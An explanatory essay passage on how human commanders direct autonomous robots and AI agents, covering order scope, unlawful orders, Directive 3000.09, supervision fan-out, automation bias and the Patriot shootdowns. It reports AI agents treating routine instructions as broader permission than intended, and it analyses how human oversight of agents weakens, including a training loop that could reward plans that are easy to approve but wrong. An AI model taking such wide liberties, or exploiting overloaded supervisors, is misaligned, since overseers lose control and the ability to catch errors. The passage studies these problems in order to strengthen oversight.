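An order to reach a goal therefore shouldn't count as permission for every step that helps. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had sometimes treated routine instructions as broader permission than anyone intended. A reasonable default is for an order to cover ordinary, reversible steps, and for the agent to ask for separate permission before doing anything that weakens a safeguard, affects people outside the task or can't be undone. The commander must have the authority to give that permission. For example, a fire officer who isn't allowed to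 order a colleague to work without an air supply can't authorise the robot to disconnect a colleague's air supply.

Orders also expire. Permission to force the doors in the right wing ends when the search does, even if nobody withdraws it. A language-model agent may still have the old order in its conversation record the next day, so its designers should give each permission an end point, such as a time or the completion of a task.

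### Orders that conflict with rules, with the law or with each other

The commander can usually waive ordinary steps in a procedure. If the procedure requires a report after each room and the commander says "Report only if you find someone", the agent should follow the commander. It should not follow an order that breaks one of the few limits the crew has marked as absolute, and the law overrides both the order and the procedure. If there is time, the agent should point out a conflict between an order and a rule before it acts, because the commander may have forgotten the rule.

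Armed forces have the most developed rules on unlawful orders. Soldiers must generally obey, and American military law presumes that an order is lawful, but the presumption doesn't cover plainly criminal orders, such as an order to shoot prisoners. Under the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a soldier accused of a war crime can't rely on a superior's order if it was "manifestly unlawful". The threshold is high because an army can't function if every soldier reviews every order, and because a soldier on the spot may not know all the facts.

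A commander who wants to commit a crime usually needs many people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. Replacing those people with agents that obey every order would remove this safeguard and make the crime easier.

But an agent with wide freedom to refuse may reject a lawful order because it misunderstands the law or lacks the fact that makes the order lawful. An enemy who can feed it false information could also make it refuse at a critical moment. The "manifestly unlawful" standard seems a sensible starting point for agents too. An agent should refuse a plainly criminal order by stopping and reporting the order, not by acting against the commander. If it is unsure about an order, it should say so and, if possible, refer the question to somebody else with authority.

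Lawful orders from two commanders can still conflict. Suppose the officer in the left wing calls the robot over to help while the officer in charge outside sends it to the right. If the robot always follows the latest order, they can keep it going back and forth across the hall. If it always follows the senior officer, it may ignore an order based on something that only the junior officer can see.

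Many fire services avoid conflicting orders by giving each person a single supervisor at any time. A robot can work the same way, with one named commander for each task and an explicit handover when that changes. Orders from anyone else go through the commander. One useful exception is to let any crew member stop the robot, at least where stopping is safe, but let only the commander restart it. If two valid orders still conflict, the robot should tell both people. If there is no time for that, it should apply a rule that everyone learned beforehand, as pilots do with the collision-avoidance system TCAS.

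The company that supplies a model may also set its own limits. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon adopted a policy that its suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic refused to remove contractual safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the US, and the Pentagon took coercive measures against the company in February and March 2026. Whichever side is right, a commander needs to know before a mission which orders the agent will refuse.

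### What US policy requires of autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is one of the few official documents that set requirements on questions such as when an agent should defer to its commander. It applies to weapons that can select or engage targets with some autonomy, but not to cyber operations or unarmed machines such as search robots.

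The directive mainly requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a person must assess the situation and decide to use the weapon, which may then operate without manual control or approval of each attack. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive doesn't define an "appropriate" level or specify who decides it. The vagueness lets one rule cover very different weapons, but it also makes the rule hard to enforce.

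The directive requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing. In the terms used by Scerri and colleagues, the weapon may ask or stand down, but it may not act alone just because nobody answered.

Operators must also be able to understand what the system is doing and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon are responsible for following the law of war and the rules of engagement.

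Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces start using them. A previously approved weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, targets or operating conditions change substantially. Exceptions include systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden attacks that leave a person too little time to decide. These systems may attack objects but not people, and an operator has to supervise them.

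This text dates from 25 January 2023 and may soon be out of date, if it isn't already. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, says that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the reviews are meant to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command and that commanders at every level remain personally accountable.

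## Can the human commander keep up with the agents?

Deferring to a commander helps only if the commander considers the question. In the fire door example, a commander who approves every proposal only adds delay, because the robot does what it would have done anyway. The commander may be able to judge the proposal but be too busy with six other robots to think about it.

### How many agents can one person direct?

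Researchers call the number of robots that one person can direct at once the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably when nobody attends to it. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working well again. The formula is

agents per person = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

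Suppose a search robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of the commander's time. While it works, the commander can attend to four others for 15 seconds each, so the fan-out is 60/15 + 1, or five. Each robot takes up 15 of every 75 seconds, or 20% of the commander's time, so five take up all of it.

This is an upper limit. It assumes that the robots are alike, work independently and never need help at the same time. It also assumes that the commander notices each request at once, switches to it instantly and has nothing else to do. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) relaxes some of these assumptions by adding the time a robot spends waiting to the interaction time. The table does this for the search robots, using invented delays.

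| What the estimate includes | Time per request | Robots per person |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction only | 15 seconds | 5 |
| Also 5 seconds to recall what this robot was doing | 20 seconds | 4 |
| Also 10 seconds while the commander finishes with another robot | 30 seconds | 3 |
| Also 30 seconds before the commander notices the problem | 60 seconds | 2 |

Even at these figures, the commander would be busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people did markedly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. If each robot takes 20% of the commander's time, that limit alone would reduce five robots to three.

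In an experiment on the effect of waiting, 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones attacking ground targets. Three people used each of the four versions of the display. The first showed the schedule as a table and the second as a timeline. The third also highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended ways to avoid them. The fourth armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds.

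Counting the waits lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% with the automatic version and by as much as 67% with the others. Problems that the operator had not noticed caused 63% of the waiting in quiet sessions and 72% in busy ones. The display with recommendations did badly in busy sessions because people became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each display, so the exact percentages mean little, but the result suggests that more advice does not necessarily mean less work.

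A computer could instead tell the operator which robot to help next, but the results of this have also been disappointing. *Task switching and single vs multiple alarms* reports experiments in which people whose attention the system directed did worse than the researchers had predicted. One possible explanation is that switching to a new task is harder when people don't choose the moment themselves.

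Neglect time also depends on the person. Olsen and Wood first measured it in *Fan-out* by leaving simulated robots to run alone, and got much longer times than people allowed in practice. Users stepped in early when they saw a dead end coming or didn't trust the robot to get round a small obstacle. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates how long a robot can manage alone from how long its supervisor thinks it can. In that study, the two most common formulas both overestimated the fan-out, and the study's model predicts a larger shortfall as the difference between the two times grows. If the commander thinks the search robot can manage for only 30 seconds, the fan-out falls from five to three. If the commander thinks it can manage for two minutes, the robot will spend half of that time stuck.

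### One commander and a hundred robots

In field exercises at US Army urban training sites, one person supervised more than 100 ground and air robots, which the formula would seem to rule out. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied the commander's workload in these exercises. According to Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, the estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commanders completed their missions.

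The explanation is that these robots worked in groups. The exercises belonged to a DARPA programme on swarm tactics, in which a commander can order a whole group to carry out a tactic, such as surrounding a building, and the robots divide up the work. The demands on the commander's attention from 100 robots in five groups are therefore closer to those of five agents than of 100. But this works only while each group can act as a unit. If ten robots run into ten different problems, the commander must handle them one at a time.

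Simultaneous problems can overwhelm a person supervising far fewer aircraft. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* describes a simulation in which certified pilots successfully supervised four drones, even in complex situations. Their performance got worse when they had to avoid other aircraft, especially when two entered the airspace at the same time from distant places.

### Drone wingmen

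The US Air Force will soon face this problem on a large scale. It has ordered two designs of Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly with piloted fighters, and wants at least 500 by 2032. Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) reports that an F-22 pilot used a tablet to control an older drone over Nevada in October 2025. A year later, an F-22 pilot directed one of the new aircraft, the YFQ-44A. The Aviationist's *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (2026) reports that the pilot gave only high-level tactical orders, which the drone's software carried out through manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

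That test involved a single drone. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports proposals for three to eight drones per fighter. In January 2025, Major General Joseph Kunkel, then the Air Force's director of force design, said that tests and simulations supported larger numbers than expected. He said fairly simple autonomy had cut pilots' workload enough to allow this, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’*. The head of Lockheed Martin said on the same day that an F-35 could already control eight drones, but this manufacturer's claim is about the aircraft and doesn't show how well its pilot copes.

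In December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, warned that "we risk drowning people in the data" once everything is connected. The two generals may both be right. Good autonomy reduces the number of orders a pilot has to give, but each drone carries sensors, and a person or a machine has to interpret their data.

The fan-out formula shows how demanding it is to direct the higher numbers of drones. A pilot also has to fly and fight, so suppose half of the pilot's attention is available for drones. With the search robot's figures of 60 and 15 seconds, the pilot could direct two. To direct eight, the pilot could give each only one sixteenth of the time, so each drone would have to manage alone for 225 seconds between 15-second interactions. Drones could easily do this on the way to a fight, but nearly four minutes is a very long time to go without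 direction during one.

Some decisions must also stay with the pilot. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that only a human operator may decide to release a weapon. If eight drones each propose a target in the same minute, a pilot with no other tasks has an average of 7.5 seconds per decision. The pilot keeps the authority to decide but may only have time to approve each proposal.

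### Complacency, automation bias and the Patriot

People who lack time tend to rely on the machine. Complacency means monitoring a machine less closely than its error rate and the stakes justify, usually because it has worked well so far. Automation bias means giving too much weight to a machine's advice, and so accepting a wrong suggestion or overlooking something the machine didn't flag. A complacent commander doesn't check the robot's camera feed, while a commander with automation bias may check it, see a person and still accept the report "room clear".

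Experience does little to correct either habit if the agent rarely makes mistakes. Suppose an agent makes 100 proposals per shift and one in 200 is wrong. A supervisor who approves everything without reading it will approve no wrong proposals on 61% of shifts. A careful supervisor who spends 30 seconds on each proposal will spend 50 minutes per shift checking them, and on most shifts will find no mistakes.

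For example, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American air-defence missile system Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a British Tornado jet returning from a mission as a missile that homes in on radar, and shot it down, killing both crew members. On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, and Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Between the two incidents, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the F-16's pilot fired at the radar, though nobody was hurt.

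The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss noted that Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft when it changed course. A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also found that the system was largely automatic and that operators had been trained to trust its software.

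Automation bias was only part of the cause. The rules for classifying missiles were too broad, the Tornado's identification equipment was probably not working, and the battery had poor communications with other units. People were there to catch such errors, but their training had prepared them to agree with the machine. Heavy missile attacks would have justified a quick response, but most of the aircraft overhead in 2003 were friendly.

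### Measuring whether pilots trust the agent

DARPA tried to measure pilots' trust as part of the programme behind the AlphaDogfight Trials and the X-62A flights, in which an agent would fly the dogfight while the pilot managed the wider battle. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that test pilots flew in two-seat L-29 training jets at the University of Iowa, where cockpit sensors recorded their physiological responses as clues to whether they trusted the agent. The researchers followed this with a simulator event in January 2023 and planned further flights in the X-62A.

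Such signals can be collected without making the pilot stop to fill in a questionnaire, but they are hard to interpret. A faster pulse may come from distrust, from the manoeuvre or from the other task. Where the pilot looks is easier to interpret, since a pilot who keeps glancing outside to check on the agent is not fully relying on it.

None of this shows whether the trust is justified. A relaxed pilot may be relying on a good agent or failing to notice a bad one. To measure calibrated reliance, researchers have to vary how well the agent performs and see whether the pilot checks it more when it is likely to be wrong.

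Improving people's reported trust in an agent may not improve their performance. In another experiment with simulated drone crews like those in Arizona, 30 teams worked with a hidden person who played the agent, and the researchers made the equipment and the agent fail. Teams warned about the agent's weaknesses kept a steadier level of trust but performed no better than teams without special training. Teams that had practised exchanging information at the right time photographed targets faster and recovered from more of the agent's failures.

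### What should the agent show its commander?

Designers often hope that people will rely on an agent more sensibly if they can see its plan and the reasons for it. Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested this with people directing several kinds of uncrewed vehicle. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered a second as a backup. Because the agent lacked some information that the participant had, such as the commander's intent, its first choice was wrong in three missions out of eight.

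The experiment compared three levels of information. At the lowest level, participants saw only the agent's plan. The second level added the agent's reasoning, and the third also added its uncertainty about the plan's outcome. Participants chose the right plan more often when they had more information. Their workload did not rise, and they took no longer to decide.

A fire commander could use the same kind of information. If a robot reports only that it is taking the west stairs, the commander has little to check. If it adds that it chose them because they are nearest, a commander who has just sent a hose crew up those stairs can see that the robot hasn't taken the crew into account. The robot could also report that it can't see above the second floor, so that the commander knows what to find out.

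More detail can also do harm. Wright and colleagues studied operators who guided a convoy with help from an agent that suggested route changes. When operators had little other information, seeing the agent's reasons made them less likely to accept bad suggestions. Also showing them the age of the report behind each suggestion, which was hard to interpret, made them more complacent again. A commander who can't make sense of an explanation in the time available may accept the advice without questioning it.

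Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments on transparency in 2022 and found generally promising effects on performance and awareness of the situation, without extra mental workload. The results were clearest where people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it. But most such experiments are short and give the participant one agent, so they don't show whether a display that helps with one plan would also help a pilot who has eight to read.

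### Do mixed teams do better than their members?

If people and agents make different mistakes, a team of both could outperform either. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own, by 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually considered a small difference.

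The average combines tasks with very different results. Combinations showed a loss on decision tasks, such as spotting a fake review, and did significantly better on creative tasks, such as producing a text or an image. But only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, and the gain there was not clearly above zero. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI helped by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding people hurt by 0.54.

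A

 weaker partner has a hard time helping. The robot and commander in the previous section disagreed on 26% of yes-or-no decisions. If their error rates were swapped, the robot would be right 90% of the time and the commander 80%, and they would still disagree on 26%. They would both be right on the same 72% of decisions, so the commander would have to settle more than 69% of the disagreements correctly for the team to do better than the robot alone. If the commander settled them by tossing a coin, the team would be right only 85% of the time.

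The experiments in that analysis date from 2020 to 2023, but later work with language models has found the same difficulty. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave nearly 1,300 members of the public descriptions of medical problems. Language models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people who consulted them did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who didn't. Users often left out important details and didn't always pick the right answer from those the model offered.

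Results for creative work are better. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Dell'Acqua and colleagues had 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble develop product ideas. Individuals with AI produced work about as good as pairs of people without it. But the study didn't test the AI alone, so it can't show that people improved on the AI's work. Both studies used models far weaker than those of late 2026. Stronger models more often outperform the people they work with, and if the pattern in the 2024 analysis holds, asking a person to approve their decisions will more often lower accuracy.

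This evidence applies only loosely to the teams considered here. In most of these experiments, the person and the AI worked on the same question, so one of them was in principle unnecessary. But a firefighter and a robot searching different wings of a building can finish sooner than either could alone, even if the robot is the better searcher, because neither can be in both wings at once. The results apply much more directly to the commander, who has to approve or reject the robot's proposals.

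### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents gets harder over time. Developers can't test everything a flexible agent might do, so somebody has to watch it while it works. But an agent produces plans and actions faster than a person can review them, and it asks for approval so often that people stop reading the requests. It also does the work that used to keep the person's skills fresh. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare case that needs a person.

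They also describe a danger specific to agents that learn from human feedback. If tired people approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, and developers treat those approvals as a sign of success, training may produce more plans of that kind. The next supervisor will then find errors even harder to spot. This feedback loop is plausible, but they present it only as a possibility and don't measure it.

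The evidence for lost skills is growing but uneven. Some of it is programmers' own accounts, and the brain recordings that Mitchell and colleagues cite come from people writing essays. A stronger result comes from medicine, where Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study did not randomly assign doctors to use the AI, so other changes at the centres could explain part of the drop.

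Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to the software and the organisation. A supervisor could record a judgement before seeing the agent's, review a finished batch of work instead of approving each step, and regularly do the job without help. Managers could plant known errors to check whether anyone catches them, rotate supervisors before they tire, and stop rewarding them for speed. The researchers acknowledge that users may dislike designs that reduce overreliance, and that monitoring supervisors is a form of workplace surveillance.

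Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections: that people will adapt, that better tools will solve the problem, and that better-aligned agents will need less supervision. The third seems the most serious, and the pooled experiments strengthen it. If the agent is right more often than its supervisor, extra human checking may overturn more good decisions than bad ones. They reply that such reliable agents don't exist yet, and that failures are inevitable in systems that serve people with conflicting needs.

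Average accuracy ignores the stakes, which mattered so much in the fire door example. An agent's few errors may come in the cases where an error kills someone, and experiments that count every mistake equally can't detect this. It makes sense to remove people from routine approvals, where they add little, and to give them enough time and practice for the few decisions where they know something the agent doesn't.

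### When known procedures help

Procedures that everyone knows reduce the commander's load considerably. An agent that handles a blocked corridor as the card prescribes can go longer without attention. The commander can direct it by naming a play, and can tell from "room four of nine" how the search is going. Suppose the commander needs 5 seconds to work out what a robot is doing when it follows the card, and 15 when it has chosen its own search order. With the earlier figures of 60 and 15 seconds, the commander can direct four robots that follow the card, but only three that choose their own order.

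The drone wingmen are moving in this direction. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in November 2026 several of them flew in formation for the first time and carried out tactics for fighting aircraft beyond visual range. A pilot who knows the tactic can predict where each drone will go next and could give one order to the whole formation.

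Procedures help much less when something happens that they don't cover, and such events often affect every agent at once. If jamming cuts off the usual route for eight drones and each needs 15 seconds of the pilot's time, the last one waits 105 seconds. A neglect time measured on ordinary missions doesn't predict this delay. If the drones have an agreed default for when nobody answers, such as flying to a safe holding point, the pilot can deal with the most urgent ones first.

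A procedure can also add to the supervisor's workload. If the rules require a person to approve 40 steps an hour for each agent, and a proper check takes 30 seconds, three agents will fill the whole hour. The supervisor will fall behind or stop checking. As the Patriot crews found, drilling people to respond quickly makes them faster but no better at noticing that the machine is wrong.

A crew should therefore have only as many agents as its commander can keep up with in the worst plausible minute, not just an average one. It can find that number in a simulator by adding agents and failures until the commander starts to miss things, then removing a few agents.
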